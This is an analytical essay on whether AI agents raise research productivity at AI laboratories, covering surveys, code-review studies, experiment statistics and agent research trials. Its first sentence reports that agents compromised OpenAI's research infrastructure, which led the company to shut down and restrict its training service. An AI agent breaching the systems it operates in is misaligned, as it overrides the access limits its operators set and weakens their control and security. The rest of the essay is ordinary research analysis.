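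On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training, then restored it with heavy restrictions. Compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows, and OpenAI also paused this training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Researchers presumably had as many ideas in July as in August but far fewer ways to run them, since a backlog can fill spare processors only when the software and the rules allow it.

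If experiments are already waiting for processors, faster coding by itself mostly lengthens the queue. OpenAI's researchers seem to be short of computing power. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports a survey that asked 101 of them what they would give up to keep their advanced coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its compute. The smaller figure for compute suggests that they would find it harder to lose than staff, though the choice was hypothetical.

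Anthropic says its employees' work with AI has produced far more ideas, tools and initiatives than the company can pursue. Ideas have also become easier to generate, so a long list of them does not prove that many are worth an experiment.

### Larger projects

The evidence that researchers attempt larger projects consists mostly of individual cases. In the most striking one, from Anthropic, Claude produced more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. If the work took a month, that is a scaled speedup of about 48. Anthropic presents it as work that would not have happened otherwise, so presumably nobody thought it worth four years of an engineer's time.

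People also take on work outside their specialism. In the 2025 study, a backend engineer, who normally works on the parts of a program that users never see, surprised the company's designers by building a complex user interface with Claude. The project may have been too large for that engineer before, even if it was ordinary work for someone else.

Records of agent use show that people are delegating bigger tasks. Anthropic had Claude rate the complexity of coding tasks from 1 to 5, and the average rose from 3.2 in February 2025 to 3.8 in August. At OpenAI, agents completed an estimated 35% of tasks of four to eight hours in October 2026, up from 13% in March. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, which could account for part of the rise. Bigger requests also don't necessarily mean bigger projects. A researcher who used to divide an experiment into ten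 requests may now make one for the same experiment.

### Longer and denser working days

People may also respond to faster tools by working longer. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, studied an American technology company with about 200 employees from April to December 2025. Ye observed the staff at work and attended their meetings. The two researchers also conducted more than 40 interviews. Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?* reports that the observation took place two days a week.

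Ranganathan and Ye concluded that AI consistently intensified work instead of reducing it. In an interview with Laura Counts, Ye described three ways this happened. People took on tasks that someone else would previously have done or that nobody would have attempted. They sent requests to AI during lunch, before meetings and in the evening. They also kept several pieces of work going at once, with agents running in the background while they reviewed code or sat in meetings. Willison (2026) recognised the effect from his own programming and called the productivity boost exhausting.

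Employees often did this without anyone asking them to. They spoke of momentum while using the tools, but when they looked back on their work as a whole, some felt busier and less able to switch off. Ye worries that colleagues and managers come to expect the higher output, which pushes people to do still more, until tiredness leads to worse judgement and more errors. In research, people would then do the reading and make the decisions that each experiment needs less well.

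This evidence describes how work changes but doesn't measure how many hours people added. The study covers a single company, which might have become busier for other reasons, and the authors describe the research as still in progress. It includes product and design staff as well as engineers, so AI researchers may respond differently. But their agents can run overnight, so they have at least as much reason to check on work in the evening.

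TechRadar reports a 77% increase in documented contributions to safety and alignment at OpenAI, which the company attributes to recruitment and to employees moving from other work. iXBT instead reports that the documented working week of safety and alignment staff grew by 77% between January and September 2026. TechRadar's account is more plausible, since iXBT's would mean that someone on 40 hours now works 71, so the figure is probably not evidence of longer hours.

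Faster researchers also change their colleagues' workloads, and the two companies report opposite effects. At Anthropic, people now merge so much code that human review has become a bottleneck. At OpenAI, researchers ask other teams for less help because agents are good at fixing problems with internal research systems. Posts in one of the main support channels have declined, and one team has stopped holding its regular sessions for troubleshooting experiments.

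### Sooner, more or larger

Researchers appear to use the time AI saves them to do more work, and this response has better support than finishing the same work sooner or taking on larger projects. Individual tasks do take less time. TechRadar reports that testing an experimental tool at OpenAI used to take several days and now takes one. But code per engineer and experiments per experimenter have both risen, whereas weekly output would have stayed level if researchers were mainly finishing the same work sooner. The evidence is stronger for code and small tools than for experiments, because OpenAI's compute grew at the same time. Larger projects certainly occur, but nobody has counted them.

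The workload has therefore grown, whereas Amdahl's law assumes that it stays fixed. Whether it has grown as much as Gustafson's law predicts is still unknown. To find out, a laboratory would need to record how long its researchers spent coding before and after they had agents, and how much faster the agents made the old tasks.

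## The value of an additional experiment

Researchers who run ten times as many experiments will usually learn less than ten times as much. How much less depends on whether the added runs refine a setting, try new ideas or check earlier results. The gain could be more than tenfold only if a few rare ideas are worth far more than all the others combined.

### Sweeps

A researcher who runs a sweep uses the best run and discards the rest. If they pick the settings for each run at random and the scores follow a normal distribution, the expected score of the best run rises slowly as they add runs.

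| Runs in the sweep | Expected best, in standard deviations above the average | Chance that one more run beats them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 in 2 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1 in 11 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1 in 101 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1 in 1,001 |

The first ten runs gain about 1.5 standard deviations, the next 90 add 1.0, and the next 900 add only 0.7. New records become rare and tend to beat the old ones by smaller margins.

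A small gain can still justify a large sweep if the final training run is expensive enough. If one standard deviation is worth 1% of the cost of training, going from 100 runs to 1,000 saves about 0.7% of that cost. For a $100 million final training run, that is $700,000, so the 900 additional runs are worthwhile if each costs less than about $780. For a $1 million final run, each would have to cost less than about $8.

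A researcher often needs only a good setting, not the best one. The chance that n random runs all miss the best 5% of settings is 0.95ⁿ, which falls just below 5% when n is 59. So 59 runs give a 95% chance of finding a setting in the top 5%, however many parameters the researcher varies at once. Reaching the top 1% with the same confidence takes 299 runs. Even the top 5% may be poor if the researcher searched the wrong range.

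The choice of runs matters as well as their number. Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, showed that random trials find good settings more efficiently than a regular grid. In the twenty-run grid of five learning rates and four batch sizes, fifteen runs are near-repeats if batch size hardly matters. Twenty random runs would have tested twenty learning rates.

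When sweeps are easy to run, comparisons between methods can also become unfair. If a researcher tunes a new method with 1,000 runs and an equally good old method with ten, the new one's best score will be about 1.7 standard deviations higher on average. *Show Your Work* (Dodge et al., 2019) proposes reporting the expected best score for each number of trials instead of a single best score. If F(v) is the chance that one trial scores no more than v, the chance that the best of n trials scores no more than v is F(v)ⁿ, so researchers can draw the whole curve from the runs they already have. In one of the paper's comparisons, a simple statistical model scored higher with up to ten trials, and a neural network scored higher with more.

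A sweep on a small model may also find a setting that doesn't suit a large one. In AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's nanochat project, contributors compete to train a model that beats GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, in the shortest time on eight processors. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, a batch of about half a million tokens (pieces of text) worked well for a 12-layer model, but Karpathy found that a million worked better for a 26-layer one. More runs on the small model would only have given a more precise estimate of its own best batch size.

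### New ideas

Researchers usually try their most promising ideas first, so the ideas they add when experiments become faster are less likely to work. Suppose a researcher used to test ten ideas a month, each with a 20% chance of being a real improvement. With a faster tool, they test ten more a month, each with a 5% chance. The number of experiments doubles, while the expected number of improvements rises by 25%, from 2 to 2.5.

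The better people are at ranking their ideas, the less the additional experiments are worth. If nobody could tell good ideas from bad ones, the second ten would be worth as much as the first. One researcher Forethought interviewed believed that many people already excel at choosing experiments, but that noise in the results limits how good anyone can become at it.

However, researchers also consider how much work an idea requires. An idea that needed a month of programming may have ranked low despite a good chance of success, and a faster coding tool moves it up the list. Unlike Cadillac tasks, such ideas may be more valuable than the ones the researcher had time for before.

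The size of the improvements matters too. Results far above the average almost never occur in a normal distribution, but in a heavy-tailed distribution they are rare yet common enough to dominate the total. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an idea is worth more than x is x^(−α) for x above 1. A smaller α means a heavier tail, and the typical best of n ideas grows in proportion to n^(1/α). The following table gives the best payoff relative to the best of ten ideas.

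| Distribution of payoffs | 10 ideas | 100 ideas | 1,000 ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Pareto, α = 3 | 1 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| Pareto, α = 1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |

With α below 1, ten times as many ideas would make the best result more than ten times as large. This pattern cannot continue forever, because an idea cannot save more than the whole cost of training, but it may hold over the range a laboratory can explore.

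*Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) uses a search model of this kind to explain why patenting stayed roughly constant while research employment rose sharply. As the best known technique improves, it becomes harder to find a better one. With Pareto payoffs, each doubling of the total research done improves the best technique by the same percentage. For example, a laboratory with 10,000 past experiments that runs 1,000 a year would need 10, 20 and 40 years for its next three doublings. If it ran 10,000 a year, they would take one, two and four years. It would reach each level in a tenth of the time, but its progress would still slow down.

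Heavy tails also affect how carefully researchers should test each idea. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo et al., 2020) studies this for experiments in which companies show different versions of a web page to different users. A few large, precise experiments are best if most of the gains come from ordinary ideas, but testing many ideas roughly is better if the gains come from rare, very large successes. Even a noisy test can detect a very large effect, and little is lost by missing a small one. The paper finds extremely heavy tails in experiments at Microsoft's search engine Bing.

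It is less certain whether AI research has such tails. One of Forethought's interviewees thought that the value of experiments probably follows a power law, as in the Pareto distribution. A search for better training data in nanochat fits that view. Karpathy tried several datasets that all made the results worse, but one that another contributor found improved them immediately. The record training time fell from about 2.76 hours to 2.02, mostly because of that change.

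A similar contest, the nanoGPT speedrun, suggests that small ideas also matter a good deal. Between May 2024 and March 2026, its 77 records cut the time to train a small model from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speedup. In METR's (2026) classification of these records, shallow and moderate ideas, such as adopting a new software library, together produced about a 21-fold speedup, which leaves only about 1.5-fold for the deeper ones. But these speedups don't measure an idea's value outside the contest. Muon, one of the deeper ideas, is a new way of adjusting a model's internal numbers during training, and the developers of much larger models such as Kimi K2 have since adopted it. The records also omit failed ideas, so they don't show how many attempts each improvement needed.

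### False findings

Two training runs with the same settings can give different results, so an idea that does nothing may look like an improvement. Suppose a test detects 80% of real improvements (its power) and passes 5% of useless ideas by chance (its error rate). The reliability of a positive result then depends on the share of tested ideas that are real improvements.

| Out of 100 ideas | 20 are real improvements | 5 are real improvements |
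|---|---|---|
| Real improvements that pass the test | 16 | 4 |
| Useless ideas that pass by chance | 4 | 4.75 |
| Share of positive results that are true | 80% | 46% |

If a laboratory that used to test only the first hundred now tests both, the number of real improvements it finds rises from 16 to 20, and the number of false ones rises from 4 to 8.75. Researchers who count positive results would see a 44% increase, although real findings have grown by only 25%.

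Repeating the successful tests removes most of the false findings. Among the less promising hundred ideas, about nine would pass the first test. If researchers retest these nine with new, independent runs and keep only those that pass again, about 93% of those kept will be true. The nine extra tests miss about one real improvement in five but add little work to the original hundred.

A stricter threshold has a similar effect. In a public contest for training small language models, OpenAI requires contestants to submit enough runs to show an improvement at p < 0.01, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time. With a 1% error rate and power still at 80%, the share of findings from the less promising ideas that are true rises from 46% to 81%. Maintaining that power takes about 1.5 times as many runs per idea.

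Repeating the training does not remove luck that comes from the test data. Researchers compare versions of a model on a validation set, data they keep out of training. Suppose the set has 1,000 questions and a hundred versions of a model are equally good, each with a 50% chance of answering any question correctly. Their scores would vary with a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points. If their mistakes were independent, the best of the hundred would appear about four points better than it is. The real exaggeration would be smaller because versions of one model get many of the same questions wrong. Testing the top scorer on the same questions again would repeat its luck, so the researcher needs to test it on questions that were not used to choose it.

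The more versions people compare on one validation set, the more they overfit to it by choosing versions that happen to suit its questions. Agents that run hundreds of comparisons overnight make this worse. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a personal survey of the field, notes that the developers of HarnessX, a system that rewrites the software around a model, measured its average gain of 14.5% on the same tasks they had used to choose the changes. Without a test on separate tasks, nobody can tell how much of that gain would carry over to other work.

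### Repeated runs and ablations

Many additional experiments have the purpose of checking a result. A researcher may train the same model several times with different seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices, and average the scores. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of σ, the uncertainty of the average is:

**standard error = σ / √n**

Four times as many runs halve the uncertainty, and ten times as many divide it by about 3.2. Repeated runs therefore have diminishing returns, though the returns diminish less sharply than those of a sweep.

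The nanochat records show that confirming a small difference can take many runs. Karpathy trained one candidate model seven times with the same command. The runs scored between 0.251 and 0.268 on a combined measure of 22 tests, and three failed to beat GPT-2's score of 0.2565. Their average was 0.0006 above GPT-2's score, but the standard deviation was about 0.005, which makes the standard error about 0.002, three times the margin. Reducing the standard error to the size of the margin would take more than 70 runs. For comparing models trained on the same data, nanochat recommends a smoother measure, the model's error in predicting text from the validation set. A researcher may learn more by switching to that measure than by doing dozens of repeat runs.

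Ablations guard against a different error, crediting the wrong component. In the earlier example of a model that improved after two changes, suppose the new data mix produced all of the gain and sparse attention did slight harm. Without an ablation, the laboratory would carry both changes into its next large training run. If the harm wasted 2% of a $50 million run, the mistake would cost $1 million. An ablation with a 5% chance of catching it would be worth $50,000, perhaps many times what the ablation costs. A second ablation of the same component would be worth less, because the first would already have made an undetected mistake less likely.

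Checks can also uncover errors that nobody was looking for. According to METR, an AI research system called Station found that the speedrun's program had been ignoring one of its settings, an error people had missed for months. A laboratory that counts only new improvements undervalues such work. But a check has no practical value if no result would change what the laboratory does next.

### Parallel and successive runs

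AI agents make it easy to launch many experiments at once, but researchers cannot use the result of one parallel run to choose another. Suppose that training fails above a certain learning rate and a researcher wants to know which of 16 intervals contains the limit. Testing the middle of the range rules out half of the intervals, and each later test rules out half of the rest, so four successive runs are enough. A single parallel batch would need 15 runs to give the same answer. In a search like this, k successive runs can distinguish 2^k intervals, while k parallel runs can distinguish only k + 1.

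If each run takes a day, the parallel search finishes in one day and the successive search in four. The researcher saves three days by using almost four times as much compute. Both searches answer the same question, so where compute is the limit, it would be a mistake to count the 15 runs as nearly four times the research output.

Learning from earlier runs also helps in real sweeps, which are less tidy. *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, an earlier paper by Bergstra and others, tested methods that use past results to choose the next settings. Random search was unreliable for deep belief networks, an older kind of neural network. On the hardest of these problems, the methods that used past results found significantly better settings than any previously reported.

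Parallel attempts are worth still less when they resemble one another. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that agents based on similar models sample from the same distribution of solutions, so adding more agents soon brings little benefit. If their results are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.5, the best of 100 attempts is expected to be only 1.8 standard deviations above the average, about as good as the best of 16 independent ones. A researcher can reduce the overlap by giving each agent a different starting point, but that takes thought. The essay suggests that few people could come up with 300 to 400 useful tasks for agents every day.

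Running experiments one after another doesn't guarantee learning either. The AI company Prime Intellect had agents work on a version of the nanoGPT speedrun. Over about 10,000 runs, it found that the agents were very good at sweeps and at combining known methods but struggled to come up with new ideas. OpenAI's Codex sometimes spent hours adjusting the same few settings.

### More insight from the same compute

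Faster tools could also help researchers learn more from each experiment. In March 2024, Forethought asked five researchers to imagine an AI company where 30 digital copies replace every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast, so research labour grows 900-fold while compute grows at its usual rate. Overall, the researchers thought AI progress might be 2 to 20 times faster.

Forethought also asked how much faster experimental work would go if the additional labour removed particular kinds of waste.

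| Researcher | No bugs | Better-designed experiments | Smaller runs wherever possible | Better allocation of people and compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 15% | 5% | 20% |
| 2 | 1.5 to 2 times | less than from fixing bugs | more than from fixing bugs | about the same as from fixing bugs |
| 3 | 2 to 5 times | 2 to 4 times | 10 times | 10 to 100 times |
| 4 | 2 to 5 times | 2 to 5 times | "massively speeds things up" | little effect |
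| 5 | 5% | 10 to 15% | 15 to 20% | 5% |

The estimates differ enormously, and the separate gains cannot simply be multiplied together. The third researcher's lowest figures would multiply to 400, yet the same person conservatively estimated that a whole project would go only 8 to 11 times faster. Several of the remedies probably prevent the same wasted runs. Forethought found the five researchers through its professional contacts and suspects they represent people who expect fairly fast progress.

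Some of the interviewees' reasons are more convincing than their numbers. One pointed out that a bug can include misunderstanding the question and realising only after running the experiment that it was misguided. If half of a team's experiments are of this kind and an hour of planning prevents them, the team learns the same amount with half the compute, even though a count of experiments would show a fall in output.

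Smaller runs seem especially promising because coding time often limits them more than compute does, so a faster coding tool allows many more of them. But some methods work only at large scale. One interviewee suggested that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's ratings of its answers, might not have improved GPT-2, although it works for GPT-3 and GPT-4. A laboratory that tested every idea on very small models could reject such a method by mistake.

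Interviewees also disagreed about whether experimental design could improve much. One researcher said that designing experiments close to optimally "isn't that much better than what competent researchers already do." Another thought that AI researchers might run more of the rare, highly valuable experiments that people miss. If so, choosing better experiments would be worth more than running more of them, because in a heavy-tailed distribution a few experiments account for most of the value. But a third interviewee believed that most progress comes from exceptional experiments that companies run anyway.

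### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, give a simple account of what happens when agents can find some improvements but not others. They compare the possible improvements to an algorithm to apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, but agents can reach only the share λ that hangs low. Let x_H and x_A be the money spent on people and on agents, and let r_H and r_A be the rates at which each finds apples within reach. Then:

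**apples remaining = λ·e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)·e^(−r_H·x_H)**

The first term counts the low apples, which both can pick, and the second counts the high ones. Suppose half of the apples hang low, r_H is 1 per million dollars, and agents find low apples at ten times that rate.

| Spending | Apples remaining after people alone have searched | Apples remaining after agents alone have searched |
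|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 90% | 68% |
| $200,000 | 82% | 57% |
| $400,000 | 67% | 51% |
| $700,000 | 50% | 50% |
| $1,000,000 | 37% | 50% |

Agents pick 43% of the apples with the first $200,000 spent on them, but only 6% with the next $200,000. The best plan is to spend about $220,000 on agents and the rest on people. In the model, the agents' work gives a one-time gain. People start with fewer apples, but they still pick the same percentage of those remaining per dollar.

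An agent that starts after people have worked on an algorithm finds fewer improvements than it would alone, but fewer remain when it finishes. In the apple-picking example, if people have picked half of the apples at every height, the agent can pick another quarter of the original total, leaving 25%. Without their work, it could never leave less than 50%. Running a second agent of the same kind afterwards adds almost nothing. Cunningham and Shetty value agents' optimisation work in March 2026 at about a week of professional labour in one passage and about a month in another. Under either estimate, two agents would not do the work of two people.

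A more capable generation of agents can reach higher and pick another batch of apples. If those improvements help build the next generation, the process could continue by itself, as long as enough apples hang just above the agents' current reach. Progress may also look smoother than this apple-picking model suggests, because developers release new AI models often and human discoveries bring more apples within reach. The apple-picking model leaves out those human discoveries and the compute that every search requires.

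Shallow improvements can still be valuable. Google's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for better programs, found a way to schedule jobs that recovered 0.7% of the company's computing power worldwide. There is also limited evidence that agents can make only shallow improvements. The four speedrun records credited to AI systems by March 2026 were all shallow or moderate, but METR considered them similar to recent human contributions and too few to support a conclusion.

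### The autoresearch run

In March 2026, Karpathy left an AI agent to search for improvements to nanochat's training program, using a system he called autoresearch. The agent changed the program, trained a small model, and kept the change if the model's error on the validation data fell. According to Fortune (2026), it ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, a success rate of about 3%.

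The agent worked on a 12-layer model. In his notes for nanochat, Karpathy reports that the changes "easily translated" to a 24-layer model and cut the time needed to beat GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The saving is 11%, or about 13 minutes, an average of 40 seconds for each successful change.

Latent Space's *Autoresearch* (2026), which summarises Karpathy's announcement, describes the changes as additive, so their gains add up when combined. This makes additional experiments more useful than they would be in a sweep where only the best run counts. Most of the changes adjusted existing parts of the program. Cunningham and Shetty mention that the changes that worked even included new random seeds. A new seed changes only the randomness in a run, so the agent had probably fitted some of its choices to chance.

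Karpathy's test on the larger model makes it unlikely that chance explains the whole gain. He trained the 24-layer model five times, and its average score was 0.2690, well above GPT-2's 0.2565. The score came from tests that the agent had not used to select its changes. A single run would have been much weaker evidence. Given the variation among the seven earlier runs, the best of 100 identical runs would be expected to score about 0.270 without any improvement.

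The new dataset that Karpathy had adopted a few days earlier accounted for most of a 44-minute saving, more than three times what the 20 changes saved together. Karpathy later reported that a second round of autoresearch had cut the time again, from 1.80 hours to 1.65. For that round, he had told the agent to look for ideas in the nanoGPT speedrun, where people had spent almost two years finding them.

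## Whether the larger volume has produced more results

Nanochat has a simple measure of success, the training time needed to beat GPT-2. Most research has no such measure, so any estimate of whether more work has produced more results has to rely on substitutes, such as workers' own estimates, software releases or expert reviews. By most of these measures, results have grown much less than the volume of work.

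### Workers' own estimates

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. Half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code. To measure speed, METR asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI, and the median answer was 3 times as long. To measure value, it asked three questions:

- How many months would you have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
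- How many copies of you, without AI, would your team have to hire to replace you?
- What fraction of the value would you have produced without AI?

The median gains in value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

The speed question measures uplift on new tasks, so METR expected it to give the highest number. In the running example, an uplift of 3 on new tasks corresponds to an uplift of 2.24 in value. The survey's value estimates are somewhat lower than that, which would happen if some of the new work consisted of Cadillac tasks. But METR had expected an even larger gap between speed and value, and the answers may be too rough for such a fine comparison. The questions about months and about the fraction of value gave different results when they should have roughly agreed.

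Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those who did may be unusually interested in AI. METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew that developers in an earlier METR trial had overestimated how much AI helped them. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect public work by only two of them, and concluded that both had exaggerated.

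METR's transcript analysis of February 2026 relied less on memory. It used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of METR's technical staff had produced in January. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work in each transcript. The author measured the time with AI by counting every ten-minute period in which the person typed at least one message. By this measure, the seven people worked about 1.5 to 13 times faster on these tasks. The person with the highest figure ran more than two agents at once on average.

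The author calls these figures a soft upper bound on the true gain, partly because the staff used Claude for work they would otherwise have skipped. In eight pull requests that one person assessed, such work accounted for about 47% of the estimated time without AI. If that work was worth nothing, a measured factor of 10 would fall to 5.3. The AI model also tended to give longer estimates than people did in the 34 cases where the author could compare them. Ten minutes spent reading Claude's output without typing added nothing to the measured working time, so people appeared faster than they were.

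The transcripts also leave out the rest of the working day, including meetings, where AI may save no time. The bound is soft because people may also benefit from AI outside Claude Code, for example in a chat window. That benefit could in principle be larger, though the author doubts it was for these seven people.

### From code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed the work of more than 100,000 GitHub developers through to finished products between 2022 and 2026, which neither of METR's studies did. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete that suggests code as a person types, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. Using all three raised commits by 180% but releases (the packaged versions that users receive) by only 30%.

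That comparison is slightly unfair because the 30% increase in releases includes no effect from agents that work alone, which cannot publish releases themselves. Without those agents, the increase in commits is about 145%, still almost five times the increase in releases.

Autocomplete shows most clearly where the gain disappears, since it helps only with writing code. Demirer and colleagues model software production as a series of stages, each of which combines the output of the previous stage with human work such as reviewing. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that more code is a poor replacement for human attention. If the human work at each stage stays the same, a standard production formula with their best-fitting values is:

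**growth at a stage = (0.75 × X⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)**

Here X is the factor by which the previous stage has grown. The exponent of −3 is (0.25 − 1)/0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. The right-hand column comes from applying the formula five times, starting with the measured growth in lines of code.

| Stage | Measured growth with autocomplete | Growth from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3.28 | starting point |
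| Files changed | 1.51 | 1.54 |
| Commits | 1.36 | 1.30 |
| Pull requests | 1.11 | 1.19 |
| Projects worked on | 1.14 | 1.13 |
| Releases | 1.10 | 1.09 |

With these values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9%. The close match is weak evidence for the model, because Demirer and colleagues chose two values to fit five numbers. They also describe the model as highly stylised. Agents that work alongside developers raised releases by 20%, more than the formula's maximum for a tool that only writes code. Demirer and colleagues think this is because agents also help with later stages. If so, better agents may bring the growth in releases closer to the growth in code.

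They also looked at whether anyone used the additional software. The number of new apps in Apple's store rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month to about 100,000 a month by April 2026. But the total number of ratings new apps received in their first three months did not rise, and neither did downloads of new Android apps or Chrome extensions. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79% to 86%.

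Demirer and colleagues conclude that the additional apps mostly fail to reach users, and they can't tell whether the apps are worse or people have no more time for them. Their figures are still consistent with a modest gain. The share of apps that received at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, so the number of such apps would have increased if the total grew by more than half.

The study is observational and covers mainly public projects. It also counts a minor update and a major new version as one release each. AI laboratories write much of their research code for internal use and never release it, so the 30% figure doesn't directly apply to them. But a finding that changes how a laboratory trains its models is probably more like a release than a commit, because somebody has to check it and fit it into a larger system.

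### Code review at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The main tools were Claude Code and Cursor. The average active developer went from opening 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many.

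Some of that increase might have occurred without AI. He and his colleagues compared developers' output with their own earlier output and with that of coworkers in the same month, and attributed a rise of about 1.5 times to the tools at April 2026 levels of use. Using another method, they estimated the average effect of adoption at only 14%. The developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain.

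The quality of the work also appears to have held up. The company merged 85% of pull requests at the end, down from 91% before, and the share that undid earlier changes stayed about the same. But people were checking much less of the code. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
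| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Because the total number of pull requests had tripled, people still commented on about 1.7 times as many as before. The number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold, until it roughly equaled the company's entire earlier output.

A steady merge rate is therefore weak evidence of steady quality, because reviewing had changed. Reverts, the pull requests that undo earlier changes, are better evidence, but they don't reveal defects that nobody has noticed or code that will be hard to maintain. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, compared with 2.1 times for new features. He and colleagues could not determine whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones written by AI, and they conclude only that quality did not suddenly collapse. They also regard the gain as an upper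 bound for the industry, because this company did not limit spending on AI tools and had made pull requests its official target.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a smaller change in a sample of 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. Throughout the period, people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without traces of AI. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traces, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very prolific people may account for it. Reviewers made fewer comments per thousand lines on both kinds over time, perhaps because they paid less attention or because they made as many comments as before on longer changes.

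### Two research questions

Weak review is a particular problem in research, where an undetected bug can lead to a false finding. Research can also fail even when the code works. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's input data no longer resembles its training data.

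For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model credit and additional credit for processors. The agents searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The original authors then reviewed the papers as they would conference submissions and scored one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

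The agents had started well, with hypotheses similar to the authors' own. But they abandoned these after testing them on small datasets they had invented or picked by hand, and such tests can easily miss a real effect. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. One human reviewer objected that an agent had concluded that no useful signal existed after trying a few without success.

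Both agents left more than half of their model credit unspent. A larger experiment budget would probably not have helped them much, since they stopped early and chose experiments that could not settle the question. They did produce a few minor findings that interested the authors. For example, a model trained only on the style of harmful answers did not start to misbehave more generally.

Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's Codex and found nearly all the same failures. They plan further tests with newer models. The agents also worked with almost no human guidance. A researcher who looked at the results after the first day might have sent them back to the better hypothesis. The experiment is therefore evidence about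 delegating a whole project, and weaker evidence about researchers who use agents for the coding and choose the experiments themselves. Kirgis and colleagues also don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended. Much of it may involve improving a measurable score, as autoresearch did.

### Scientific papers

Scientists outside AI laboratories also produce more with AI, and it is similarly unclear how much their fields gain. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.1 million preprints and 28,000 peer review reports. Scientists who began drafting with language models then produced 23.7 to 89.3% more papers, depending on field and background. Complex writing had previously been a sign of a better paper. Language models reversed that relationship, and many of the new manuscripts were elaborately written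 but had little substance.

The journal version, *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2025), dated each author's adoption of AI from their first manuscript with statistical traces of AI writing, then compared their output with that of similar authors who showed no such traces. This method can miss people who edit the AI's text thoroughly. It may also date adoption to a busy period, because someone who submits more manuscripts has more chances to trigger the detector. And faster writing doesn't necessarily mean more research, since a scientist can divide the same experiments among more papers.

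*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which *Nature* accepted, examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. It reports that scientists who use AI methods publish 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who don't and receive 4.84 times as many citations. But as a group, the AI papers cover a 4.63% narrower range of topics, apparently because AI is easiest to apply where data is plentiful. Scientists who follow up on these papers also engage with one another 22% less.

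Productive scientists may be more likely to adopt AI, so the threefold difference does not measure what AI adds. Hao and colleagues still found an advantage when they compared people with similar early careers. Most of their evidence concerns older methods such as image classifiers, and they left out computer science. The narrowing is also small compared with the difference in output, but it illustrates how individual researchers can gain more than their field if many of them use the same tool on the same data-rich problems.

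### Progress in AI as a whole

If AI companies were getting proportionally more results from their larger workloads, their models should be improving faster. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines AI models' scores on many tests into a single scale. The best score has risen by about 14 to 16 points a year since 2024, with no clear further acceleration in 2026. Over roughly the same period, merged code per engineer at Anthropic increased eightfold.

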